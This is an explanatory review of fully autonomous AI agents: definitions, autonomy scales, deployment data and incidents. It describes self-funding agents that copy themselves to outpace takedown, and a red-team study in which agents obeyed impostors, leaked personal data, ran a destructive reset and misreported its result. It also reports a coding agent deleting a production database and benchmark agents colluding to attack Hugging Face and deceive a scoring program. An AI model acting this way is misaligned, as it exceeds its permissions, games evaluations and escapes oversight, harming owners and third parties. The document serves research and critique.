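# Fully autonomous AI agents: their uncertain consequences and the research needed before deployment

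## What makes a software agent fully autonomous?

An AI agent is a computer program that takes a goal, works out steps towards it and carries them out using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a banking system. Its designers may have a person approve the plan, answer questions along the way or take over when something goes wrong. A fully autonomous agent runs without this human involvement. Engineers built simple agents for board games and other closed settings decades ago. Interest in general-purpose agents revived around 2023, once large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) could write usable plans and computer code.

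According to *Lost in Definition*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, vendors and consultancies apply "agentic" to everything from simple chat assistants to systems that start actions on their own and run for long periods without direct supervision. This confusion undermines the testing of such systems for national security use.

### A model, a scaffold and a loop

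On its own, a language model only turns one piece of text into another. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) (Toner, Bansemer et al., 2024), describes the software a model needs around it to act. This software, called a scaffold, is usually a simple program that automatically writes prompts for the model and converts its output into commands that other software can execute.

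Suppose the goal is to pay an invoice. The scaffold sends the model the goal, a list of available tools and the text of the invoice. The model returns a command naming a tool and its inputs, such as a search of the firm's purchase orders for number 4471. The scaffold runs the search and puts the result into the next prompt. The model compares the purchase order with the invoice and returns another command, and this repeats until the model outputs a message that the job is complete or the scaffold stops the loop. Observing, planning, acting and checking are all implemented as messages between the model and the scaffold. The scaffold also provides memory by storing notes and earlier results and adding the relevant ones to later prompts, because the model itself retains nothing between calls.

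The first open-source projects of this kind, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, appeared in 2023 and got stuck far more often than they finished a task. Toner and colleagues still credit them with the important discovery that the gap between generating text and taking actions may be much smaller than people had assumed. An agent can also affect the physical world without a robot body. For example, a program that manages a shop's stock can have goods delivered to an address or hire people through an online platform.

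### Capability, autonomy, permissions and goals

People who call an agent "autonomous" may mean any of four things. One is capability, which is how well the agent does a task. Another is autonomy itself, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. By this definition, a mediocre agent that runs all night unsupervised is more autonomous than a very capable one that must consult its user before each action.

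Permissions are the accounts, files, money and tools that the agent can technically use. Feng and colleagues treat access to tools as part of what they call agency, which they separate from autonomy. Their example is a program that can use only a calculator but runs continuously in the background, so it has high autonomy but almost no permissions. The opposite combination, low autonomy with broad permissions, is more familiar. Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025), a post from a company that hosts AI models, describes an agent with access to a bank account so that it can shop for its owner. That access would also let it empty the account.

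A fully autonomous agent does not need purposes of its own. It can pursue a goal that a person wrote down word for word, and much confused argument comes from supposing otherwise. Most discussion assumes that a person sets the goal, but Hugging Face distinguishes autonomy from proactivity, which is goal-directed behaviour that no user has directly specified, as when a system monitors a refrigerator and buys food without its owner's knowledge.

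### Older definitions, and an early warning

Research from the 1990s anticipated much of this. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagined a software robot, or "softbot", whose user tells it to bring disk use below 90 per cent. It does so by deleting irreplaceable files without first copying them to tape. They warned that society "will reject autonomous agents" unless researchers found credible ways to make them safe.

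They proposed giving the agent's planning program two kinds of rule that it could check itself. The stricter kind, *dont-disturb*, names a condition that no step may break. Let W₀ be the state of the world when the agent receives its command and Wⱼ the state after step j. A plan of n steps satisfies *dont-disturb(C)* if, for every j from 1 to n, each instance of C that held in W₀ also holds in Wⱼ. For the softbot, C might be "this file still exists or has a copy on tape". Before adding a deletion to the plan, the planner computes when it would break the rule, which here means when the file has no copy. In that case, it must either archive the file first or reject the deletion, even if the disk stays full. The agent need not repair violations that already existed when it received the command. The weaker kind, *restore*, must hold only at the end of the plan, and a direct order overrides it.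 For example, a *restore* rule can make the agent recompress the files it opened, unless the user's command requires otherwise.

To get this guarantee, Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent has complete and correct knowledge of the starting state, that nothing else changes the world while it acts, and that every action has predictable effects. None of these assumptions holds for a program that reads email from strangers and clicks through live websites. They did not claim to have found the right design, and their solution is now less relevant than their example, in which the agent achieves exactly the stated goal but destroys something its user never thought to mention.

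A year later Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings offered a definition of an agent that is still cited. Their agent operates without direct human intervention, has some control over its own actions and internal state, communicates with other agents, responds to changes around it and takes the initiative towards goals. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, reviewed that definition and nine others before proposing their own. Their autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", in ways that affect what it will sense later. They concede that a thermostat meets this definition, but a payroll program does not, because its output does not normally change its later input and because it runs once and then waits to be called again. Although they call the agenda the agent's own, software pursues goals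 that somebody else designed into it. They also noted that a human can pull the plug, "but not always", because programs that move between machines on the internet may be impossible to recall.

A test that a thermostat passes can't show how much supervision an agent needs, so Toner and colleagues treat being an agent as a matter of degree. They consider a system more agentic if it pursues more complex or longer-term goals, operates effectively in more open and unpredictable environments, makes and adapts its own plans instead of following set instructions, and acts directly instead of advising someone who acts. A chatbot that suggests hacking techniques ranks low, a system that wins a staged hacking contest ranks higher, and one that carries out a real intrusion from a single high-level instruction ranks higher still. These characteristics are useful for seeing where the technology is heading.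 They are less useful for defining full autonomy, because operating effectively in a difficult environment is partly a measure of skill, and because none of the four concerns whether a person is supervising the system. An agent that manages a factory would rank high whether or not a human manager reviewed its production schedule every week.

### Five ways to pay a supplier

Feng and colleagues instead propose a scale based on the user's role, with five levels called operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They illustrate it with an agent that researches the economic impact of generative AI. The model, tools, computer and request are the same at each level, and only the division of labour between user and agent changes. The same method can be applied to a more routine task with more money at stake.

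Imagine a firm whose agent can read the invoice inbox, look up purchase orders and send bank transfers. This week the inbox contains four problems. The first is a duplicate invoice for €900. The second is an invoice for €1,840 that the model misreads as €18,400. The third is a message from a fraudster who poses as a regular supplier and gives a new bank account for a payment of €7,000. The fourth is a genuine invoice for €5,000 for goods that arrived broken. The accounts clerk knows about the damage only because the warehouse phoned her.

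When the clerk is the operator, she decides which invoices to pay and in what order, and she authorises every transfer. The agent looks things up and fills in forms when she asks it to. She could catch all four errors, but she might miss some, since clerks were already falling for forged letters long before agents existed.

As a collaborator, she shares the work with the agent. It drafts a plan for the week, which she edits. She keeps the tasks she trusts it with least, such as new suppliers and changes of bank details, while it matches routine invoices to orders. Both work in a shared ledger, and she can take over any item at any time. The forged letter now comes to her. The duplicate and the misread figure are in the agent's share, so she will catch them only if she reads its entries. There she would also recognise the entry for the broken goods by the supplier's name.

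The consultant has less control than the role suggests. The agent plans and runs the whole batch and sends her questions, perhaps about which suppliers to pay first when cash is short. She can pause the run, comment and ask for changes, but she may have no way to take over directly. She depends heavily on the agent to raise problems. A well-designed agent will query the new bank account, but it has no reason to query the broken goods, because no document mentions them. The first safeguard to weaken is therefore the clerk's knowledge of things that nobody wrote down.

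An approver sets conditions in advance and afterwards mostly answers yes or no. Suppose the clerk requires approval for any transfer above €10,000 and for any new payee. The misread invoice requires her approval, so she can stop the payment. The payments for the duplicate and the broken goods fall below the limit, so they go through without her approval. Whether she sees the forged letter depends on whether the software counts an old supplier with a new account as a new payee. Feng and colleagues' open questions for this level include how an agent can reliably tell which actions need approval. They also include rubber-stamping, since an approver is unlikely to consider the fortieth request of the morning as carefully as the first. Feng and colleagues argue that when a simple approval is the only safeguard against a dangerous result, an agent's risks are similar to those of an agent that needs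 no approval.

As an observer, the clerk decides nothing about any payment. She has an activity log and an emergency switch that stops everything the agent is doing. She may still discover all four errors, but she will normally see them in the log only after the transfers have gone through, and the switch halts the correct payments too. Feng and colleagues concede that the risks of this design may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They think it may be justified in sealed test environments, and where the material is so complex that a person's intervention would make the result worse.

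### Two meanings of "fully"

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rank systems by how much of a program's flow the model controls. At the first level, the program prints the model's output. At the second, the model chooses between branches that a developer wrote. At the third, it chooses a function and its inputs. At the fourth, as a "multi-step agent", it decides what to do next and whether to continue. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code, and they call only this level "fully autonomous". They draw the line there for security reasons. On the first four levels, developers control the code that the agent can reach and can, for example, block communication with outsiders, but an agent that writes its own code can open breaches that no developer foresaw.

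The two scales can classify the payment agent very differently. If it works by calling a fixed set of functions in a loop, it is a multi-step agent in all five versions, including the one in which the clerk only reads the log. Feng and colleagues would call that last version fully autonomous, but Mitchell and colleagues would not. Conversely, an agent that writes its own data-analysis scripts and shows each one to a person before running it matches the top row of the second scale, yet its user is at least as involved as an approver on the first. (The fuller wording in Mitchell and colleagues, code "beyond predefined constraints", might exclude this agent from the top row, depending on what counts as a constraint.) The user still has an off-switch at the highest level of the first scale, whereas Mitchell and colleagues worry that freely written code could override human control, including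 the off-switch.

Neither scale is enough by itself. The code-based scale misses the unattended payment agent, which can lose a lot of money without writing any code. In the role-based scale, Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI agent, so a chain of agents that consult and approve one another could rank low with no human involved. Their suggested way of assigning levels also blurs the distinction they set out to draw between capability and autonomy. An evaluator would first run the agent on benchmark tasks without help and, if it fell short of a pass mark, add human help round by round until it succeeded. An agent that passed unaided would count as level five. This procedure measures capability, because it finds the least help the agent needs to succeed. How much supervision the agent has at work depends on the deployer, the person or organisation that puts it to use.

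From here on, a fully autonomous agent means one that chooses its own steps and acts without a person approving or supervising them, and without any practical human check on what it may do. Approval by another agent does not count as human approval. An off-switch counts as a check only if somebody is watching closely enough to use it before the harm is done and has time to do so. A clerk who reads the log on Friday cannot stop a transfer made on Tuesday. Limits that people set beforehand also count as checks if the agent cannot remove them, so a payment agent with a daily spending cap enforced by the bank falls somewhat short of full autonomy even if nobody reads its log.

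On this definition, whether an agent is fully autonomous depends on its design and permissions, not on the model's skill. The firm in the example could move its agent from the fourth level to the fifth in an afternoon by switching off the approval step and letting the agent keep its access to the bank password. The model would not change, so it would make the same mistakes as before.

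## How do the agents already in use differ from fully autonomous ones?

Software has run unattended for decades. Trading programs place orders faster than any trader could approve them, web crawlers fetch pages for search engines, and driverless cars carry passengers. These systems are manageable mainly because each has a narrow job. A trading program cannot write to customers, and a crawler reads pages but buys nothing. A driverless car encounters far more varied situations, but its software only steers, accelerates and brakes. Engineers therefore know in advance what kinds of action to test.

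Agents built on language models can do a much wider range of tasks. The same program can repair a website and order office chairs, so the companies that sell these agents have mostly kept a person overseeing them. Coding and browser agents usually take one request at a time from a user who can watch the work. Persistent personal agents, of which OpenClaw is the best known, keep running between requests. A few experimenters have gone further and given an agent a wallet from which it must pay for its own servers, as in a project called Conway. The table compares typical set-ups, but individual products can differ.

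| | Older automatic software | Supervised coding and browser agents | Persistent personal agents (OpenClaw) | Self-funding experiments (Conway) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | Developer or operator, in advance | User, one request at a time | Owner, through requests and standing instructions | Creator, in an opening prompt; the agent chooses how to earn |
| Range of actions | Narrow and fixed | Files, terminal commands, web pages | Whatever the owner's files, accounts and installed skills allow | Servers, a cryptocurrency wallet, web domains, paid services |
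| Length of unattended work | Indefinite, within the one task | Mostly seconds or minutes, sometimes hours | Days or longer | Until the money runs out |
| Who can stop it | Operator | User, though some products offer no easy way to step in mid-task | Owner, by ending the process or withdrawing its passwords | Server host or model supplier |
| Who pays for it | Operator | User or employer | Owner | The agent's wallet, once a person has put in the first money |
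| Whether it can change or copy itself | No; developers update it | It can write code, but developers update the product | It can save new procedures and notes; copying depends on its permissions | Its creator designed it to do both |

### Thirty products, judged by their documents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 agents that were publicly available at the end of 2025, chosen from 95 candidates that language models found by searching the web. To qualify, an agent had to do most of a task without its user, make at least three tool calls on its own towards a high-level goal, change things on a computer as well as read them, and cope with vague instructions. It also had to be prominent, as shown by 10,000 web searches, 20,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, or a developer that was worth at least $1 billion or appeared on one of several lists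 of leading AI companies. People also had to be able to set it up without programming and use it for general work. This excluded tools that only write code, but Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, qualified because people can use it for other work too. The final list has 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents for their own workflows.

The team graded autonomy using the five user roles, from operator (level 1) to observer (level 5). Kevin Feng worked on both projects. Seven researchers filled in 45 fields of information for each agent, and a colleague checked every entry. Most agents received a range of levels because the same product can behave very differently from task to task. Chat applications mostly fell between levels 1 and 3. Browser agents reached levels 4 and 5, and two of them, Perplexity's Comet and the agent from Browser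 Use, gave users no way to take part once a task had begun.

On the business platforms, the work is at level 1 or 2 while an employee designs an agent on screen, choosing what triggers it and what it may access. Once deployed, the agent starts by itself when an email arrives or a database entry changes, and it often operates at levels 3 to 5. In six of the thirty products, no person takes part while such a task runs. These agents work like the payment agent of the previous section with its approval step switched off, and companies were already selling them in 2025.

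*Further Details*, on the AI Agent Index's website, counts 13 agents with "frontier levels of autonomy". It doesn't define the phrase, though the natural reading is levels 4 and 5. Developers had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself, as distinct from the model inside it, for only four of the 13 (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use). Of all 30 agents in the index, 25 had no disclosed internal safety results and 23 had no public information about third-party testing. Staufer and colleagues found a documented pause or stop control for 20 agents, but found none for four that act autonomously. On some business platforms, customers can stop all their agents at once but not individual ones.

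Websites publish a file called robots.txt that lists the pages automated visitors should leave alone. Six of the thirty products have documentation stating that their crawlers respect this file, but agents acting for a particular user often ignore it. Perplexity argues that such an agent works just like a human assistant and so may go where its user may go. Website owners mostly cannot check who is visiting. Of the thirty products, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically so that a site could confirm where they came from.

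Staufer and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their index. They read documents and tried demonstrations but ran no experiments, so they cannot say how often an agent fails or whether a stop button works. An empty field means that they found no information, because the company either did not publish its test results or never tested at all. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, and 23 per cent responded, but only four companies gave substantive comments. The number of empty fields also changed, from 198 of 1,350 in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* to 227 in the paper. The index excludes agents that AI companies run only internally, which Staufer and colleagues consider much more opaque.

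Agents' autonomy in practice is also hard to judge because product documents describe the most independence a customer can grant, not how much customers actually grant. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, requires approval of actions by default, but a business can let the same agent run in the background without approval.

### How much room users give Claude Code

Usage records can show how the agents already in use differ from fully autonomous ones, at least for one supplier, Anthropic. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on records from Claude Code and from the company's API, which lets other firms' software use its models. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code. Through the API, it sees individual tool calls from thousands of customers but cannot reliably tell which calls belong to the same job. The researchers sampled about 998,000 of those calls at random.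 Privacy rules kept them from reading the material, so they had Claude classify it.

Anthropic measured unattended work by the turn, which runs from the moment Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. At the 99.9th percentile, turn length rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat as the number of users doubled. The rise was smooth, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that models could already handle more autonomy than people were giving them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". It compares the figure with an outside estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. It concedes that the comparison is loose, because that estimate measures how hard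 a task is and not how long the model runs. Turn length also depends on speed, so a faster model that finishes the same job sooner appears less autonomous.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but the user can switch this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's interpretation is that newcomers check each step beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

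That is plausible, but the same numbers also have less reassuring explanations. Someone who approves each step individually has little need to interrupt, so a higher interruption rate among people who automatically approve every step does not establish that they are watching more closely. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are also unusual. They may have trusted the tool more from the start, in which case the curve partly reflects differences between people rather than changes in individual behaviour. And in the 91 per cent of turns without an interruption, it is impossible to tell from a log whether the user watched and was satisfied or was away.

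The agent's own questions also act as a check. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason, accounting for 35 per cent of stops, was to offer a choice between approaches, while 11 per cent of stops were requests for approval. Anthropic admits that it does not know whether Claude Code stopped at the right moments. This check also depends on the model detecting its own uncertainty. A payment agent that misreads €1,840 as €18,400 and detects no uncertainty will not stop to ask.

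Over the API, 73 per cent of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87 per cent of calls on tasks of minimal complexity to 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Nearly half of all the calls came from software engineering, where a programmer can test a change and usually reverse it, so these averages are a poor guide to finance or medicine. The researchers could not always tell a real action from a simulated one, and customers may have staff who check results later, which Anthropic cannot see.

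All of this evidence comes from one company studying its own product, with its own model as the classifier. A later Anthropic report covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and says that users by then spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. The report extends the period covered, but it isn't an outside check because it comes from the same company.

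### OpenClaw and agents that stay on

Claude Code normally responds to a request someone has just made, whereas OpenClaw, an open-source agent created by Peter Steinberger and earlier called Clawdbot and Moltbot, runs continuously. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe OpenClaw and its derivatives as the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. OpenClaw became prominent too late for the AI Agent Index, whose list of thirty agents closed on 31 December 2025. Staufer and colleagues do say that it and Moltbook, a social network where such agents post to one another, raised public attention and concern to new heights.

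*From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this type by its combination of a workspace and skills. The workspace is a lasting set of files, terminals, browsers, logs and permissions that keeps the agent's earlier work available. A skill is a stored procedure that covers the order of the steps, the checks between them and what to do when one fails. Suppose an owner asks for a monthly expense report. An earlier tool-calling agent would have to work out the whole job each month, and one malformed command could derail it. A workspace agent can save the procedure after the first month, run it again in the second, and compare the result with the first month's file.

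A persistent agent can also repeat its mistakes. If it files a private dinner under travel in March and saves that rule, it will make the same error in April's report, and the owner has less reason to check because March seemed to go smoothly. Zhang and colleagues list memory, the build-up of errors over long tasks and the side effects of executable actions among the main unsolved problems. Still, OpenClaw in its usual form depends on a person for nearly everything. The owner supplies the accounts, pays for the model, and can stop the agent by shutting down the process or withdrawing its passwords.

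### An agent that pays its own way

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe what it would take to remove that dependence. Their self-sovereign agent is a lasting AI system that plans and acts online without real-time oversight or continuing human participation. It funds its own operation, can move or copy itself so that no single party can easily shut it down, and can change its methods when conditions change. The agents they analyse keep a goal that a developer set, such as making money. They present the design to study its risks and do not recommend building it.

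They arrange the path in four levels, which are separate from the five user roles. At level 1 a sponsor pays the bills. Level 2 begins when the agent controls money and expects to break even over some period, such as a week:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

Here E[R] is expected revenue, and the costs on the right cover model use, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. An agent that costs $30 a day therefore needs expected revenue of at least $30 a day. Even a rich agent at this level can lose everything if its host closes its account.

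At level 3, the agent removes that weak point by copying itself. It rents new machines, transfers its keys and memory, and restarts there. The group of copies survives if it grows faster than others can remove it, which Qu and colleagues write as λ_spawn > λ_takedown. If server companies shut down three copies a week, the agent would need to start more than three a week. At level 4, it also rewrites its own strategies and code, tests the changes and reverses those that fail, so it can keep running when a platform changes its rules.

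Many of the components of a fully autonomous agent already exist. Anyone or any program that holds the key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend from it without proof of human identity. Some suppliers of models and servers accept cryptocurrency, new protocols such as x402 let software pay without a person operating it, and ordinary deployment tools can copy a program to a new machine. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes a program that combines several of these components. A person starts the program on one server, and the network that grows from it is meant to rent more servers and copy itself, guided only by economic settings that each copy inherits. The developers ran the unmodified program on replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server market, but have not yet released it at full scale on the real ones.

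Qu and colleagues found that existing agents fall short of full autonomy mostly in earning money. In the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test on freelance projects, even leading agents completed only about 2.5 per cent of the projects to a professional standard. Models have improved since then, so that figure is a baseline rather than a measure of current performance. No comprehensive benchmark measured an agent's income and costs together. Agents also lost track of what they were doing on long jobs because small early errors carried into later steps, and agents that altered their own memory or strategy sometimes became worse at tasks they had already mastered. Earlier experiments such as Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social-media account and wallet, avoided the earning problem by relying on one source of money, typically joke cryptocurrencies.

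Sigil Wen announced the best-known attempt in February 2026. His project, Conway, offers servers and web domains to software that pays from a wallet, and his agent, Automaton, runs on it. According to SourcePulse's *automaton by Conway-Research*, Automaton creates a wallet and an access key, reads an opening prompt, and then runs in an ordinary agent loop. Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas* reports that it can use any profit to start and fund a copy of itself. Sigil Wen writes in the project's documentation that if the agent cannot pay, "it stops existing."

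Automaton is less independent than advertised. It runs on existing models such as Claude and GPT, according to Banyan Hill's *The Internet Is Being Rebuilt for Machines*. In Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?*, one of the objections from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is that an agent that depends on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models is hardly sovereign. Wen also reported buying more physical servers for Conway. A model supplier or the server host could therefore stop the agent no matter how much money it had. Conway's website claims that the first automaton is already earning money, but neither Banyan Hill nor Pplware reports an amount.

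The figures others have published are small. In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, testers gave an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a live iPhone app, an unlocked computer, $350 and unlimited use of the model, and told it to grow the business. After 24 hours and 1,129 tool calls, the app had gone from 61 users to 66, with no new revenue. The cash balance had fallen to $250.50, and the headline puts the loss at $447. The testers paid for the model separately, so the agent did not have to cover what would normally be one of its main costs. One day is a short trial for any business, but the agent was still some way from breaking even.

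A longer record exists, though nobody appears to have verified it. In *79 days 2370 spent 50 earned*, the blogger samiopenlife, writing as an agent, reports earning $50 and spending $2,370, or about two cents earned for every dollar spent. The blogger also reports that one publishing platform suspended the account and a job market for agents rejected every bid. In *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’* (September 2026), Bronsdon describes agents on a service called iLands that email people for paid work to cover their running costs. He paid because he was curious about the agent, and payments made out of curiosity will not support many agents.

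According to OhmyNews' *'사용자 사망' 알리자, AI가 가장 먼저 한 행동... 섬뜩했다*, an open-source developer told several AI models that their owner had died and that they needed nobody's permission. One of them, Gemini 4 Neon, reportedly opened a wallet, started about 40 subordinate agents and won around $5 in online contests within 30 hours. It ran inside the developer's own software, which lets an agent schedule its own work and edit its own code. The account rests on his posts. OhmyNews reports that he stopped the agent by cutting its internet and cloud connections, but his English words, quoted in the article, could equally mean that this did not work.

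### Missing ability or withheld permission?

Wen, quoted by Cryptoast, thinks permission has replaced intelligence as the bottleneck. He is largely right about unattended work inside someone else's business. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop the agent in four products, including IBM watsonx and n8n, which both run with no person involved. The customer still decides which accounts and databases such an agent can reach, and those limits may be the only human check left. If the customer grants broad access and nobody reads the log, the product is already fully autonomous in practice. Claude Code lets users turn off the approval step, and experienced users do so in more than 40% of sessions.

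Agents already in use have had trouble supporting themselves. The Bottleneck Labs agent had a computer with administrator rights, a bank account and a working product, but it sold nothing. Suspended accounts and rejected bids explain some of the other agents' failures, but it is hard to separate these barriers from a lack of ability, because a platform may ban an agent for poor work.

In ordinary products, the autonomy an agent is allowed also depends partly on how well it performs. Bengio and colleagues say that uncertainty about reliability, security and trustworthiness discourages adoption, so much of the permission that firms withhold is withheld because agents make mistakes. Better models would weaken that reason, and more firms might then stop requiring approval. If the deployment overhang Anthropic describes is real, some users are already more cautious than they need to be. Anthropic's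 records are not enough to establish this, because a person could step in during most of the sessions it could follow closely, and an agent that does well under those conditions may do worse when left alone.

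## What have agents done when they had wide access and little supervision?

To find out what can go wrong when agents work on their own, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, set up six OpenClaw agents and invited AI researchers to try to break them. Over two weeks, twenty participants found at least ten significant security breaches. The paper describes eleven cases in detail.

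Each agent ran day and night on its own virtual machine, separate from anyone's personal files. It could run any command there, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite its own operating instructions. It had an email account and talked to people and other agents on the chat service Discord. Four of the agents used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Every agent had an owner, but most of the attacks came from people with no authority over it.

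### Obeying the wrong person

One researcher asked an agent called Ash, which belonged to a colleague, to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed, but then revealed in a public channel that a secret existed, and she told it to delete her email about it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, but when she kept pressing, it found that it could reset its whole email set-up. It called this the "nuclear" option and went ahead after she had approved it twice. The reset destroyed its own access to the mailbox, which its owner had to restore by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but its owner found the email still on the mail provider's website.

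The reset command worked as designed, so the mistakes came earlier. Ash never established whether a reset on its own machine would remove an email from the provider's server. It asked for confirmation before a drastic step, as a cautious agent should, but it asked the stranger who wanted the step taken instead of the owner who would bear the consequences. Requiring approval therefore won't protect people unless the agent can tell whose approval it needs.

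In another case, the researchers planted a Social Security number, bank details and medical information in the mailbox of an invented owner. His agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for the number, but when the same person asked for the full email, Jarvis sent it unredacted. Jarvis reacted to the wording of the request and did not check what its reply contained.

Ash also obeyed an impostor. In a channel where they had already talked, it noticed that his account was not the owner's and refused to help. In a new private channel it had no record of that conversation, so it accepted him as the owner and followed his orders to delete its memory and settings files and change who had administrative access.

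Shapira and colleagues conclude that agents tend to satisfy whoever speaks to them most urgently, recently or forcefully. They think better engineering can fix some of the failures, such as the missing delete function. They are less hopeful about prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in an email or web page as if its user had given them. A language model receives its owner's orders and a stranger's email as the same kind of text, and a stranger can easily imitate a line in its instructions that names the owner.

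The agents also resisted many attempts to manipulate them. One refused more than 14 variations of a request that included fake system commands, and another would not forge an email's sender address even as a harmless exercise. When a researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file, Mira complied but Doug refused. Doug then warned Mira that the request looked like manipulation, and they agreed on a stricter policy without prompting from the researchers.

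These agents had wide access but were less independent than the set-up allowed. OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes to look for work, but the agents rarely used this to pursue long projects. They went back to their owners for detailed instructions even when told to act alone. Scheduled tasks often failed to start, so a person had to trigger them. The study is therefore better evidence about permissions than about long unattended work, with a few exceptions. A researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages, and they kept going for at least nine days. When asked to monitor one file, Ash left two programs running in the background with no condition for stopping and reported that the set-up was complete.

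### Damage in ordinary use

The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the live database and all the backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform. Nobody was attacking the agent. The outage lasted 30 hours, and customers lost reservations and other records. An AI system wrote the OECD's summary, so its explanation of the cause deserves some caution. But if the deletion took nine seconds, a person watching the screen would have had little chance to stop it. A limit on permissions would have helped, such as keeping at least one backup where the agent could not reach it.

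Agents can also harm people who never chose to use them. One published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of open-source software, who had not deployed the agent and could not switch it off. It is unclear from the post how much of the attack the agent's owner requested. In a related case from *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher posing as the owner gave the agent Ash an invented accusation against a named man and told it to spread the word. Ash emailed its whole contact list within minutes, without checking the claim.

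### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 far more capable agents broke into a real company. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent receives software with a known weakness and must write an attack that exploits it. To prove success, the agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the test without its usual safety filters to measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

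Some of the tasks had no legitimate solution. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs are impossible to attack in the permitted way.

OpenAI let Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research work at its offices for six days to investigate what its agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that agents stuck on impossible tasks had searched their surroundings for another way to pass. On 8 July, one agent left a request for help on a shared software service where other agents could see it. Within hours, more than 50 agents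 were using the service as a message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that "thousands" of agents used the message board, which is too high. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but most never used the board.

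About 95 per cent of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The attackers used passwords and keys that people had left exposed on the internet, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run commands on 41 production servers, gain administrator-level access to a group of machines and download four private code repositories.

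The two reports disagree about the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Early coverage, such as Fortune (2026), likewise reported that they wanted answers from Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce the flag for any task. The agents did not rely on it because they had read the paper on ExploitGym and expected the scoring program to check their activity logs and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. So they set out to deceive the scoring program, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how it worked. OpenAI ran no such check, so the hundreds of agents that broke into Hugging Face could have submitted their flags and passed.

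The second account is more convincing because it explains why agents that could already generate the answers kept going. It also rests on about 1,300 activity logs that include the models' chains of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. Some agents may still have been looking for solutions, since OpenAI found message-board requests for material about its tests. An early public account has also changed on this point. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes an edit that replaced firm language about answer keys with a statement about apparent connections.

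The investigation has serious weaknesses. Many of the logs were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so Wijk and colleagues had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do most of the reading. These assistants made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and the investigators cannot rule out that the assistants lied. OpenAI chose the dates covered and could remove unpublished information, though the investigators say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report called these terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access that American transport-accident investigators have.

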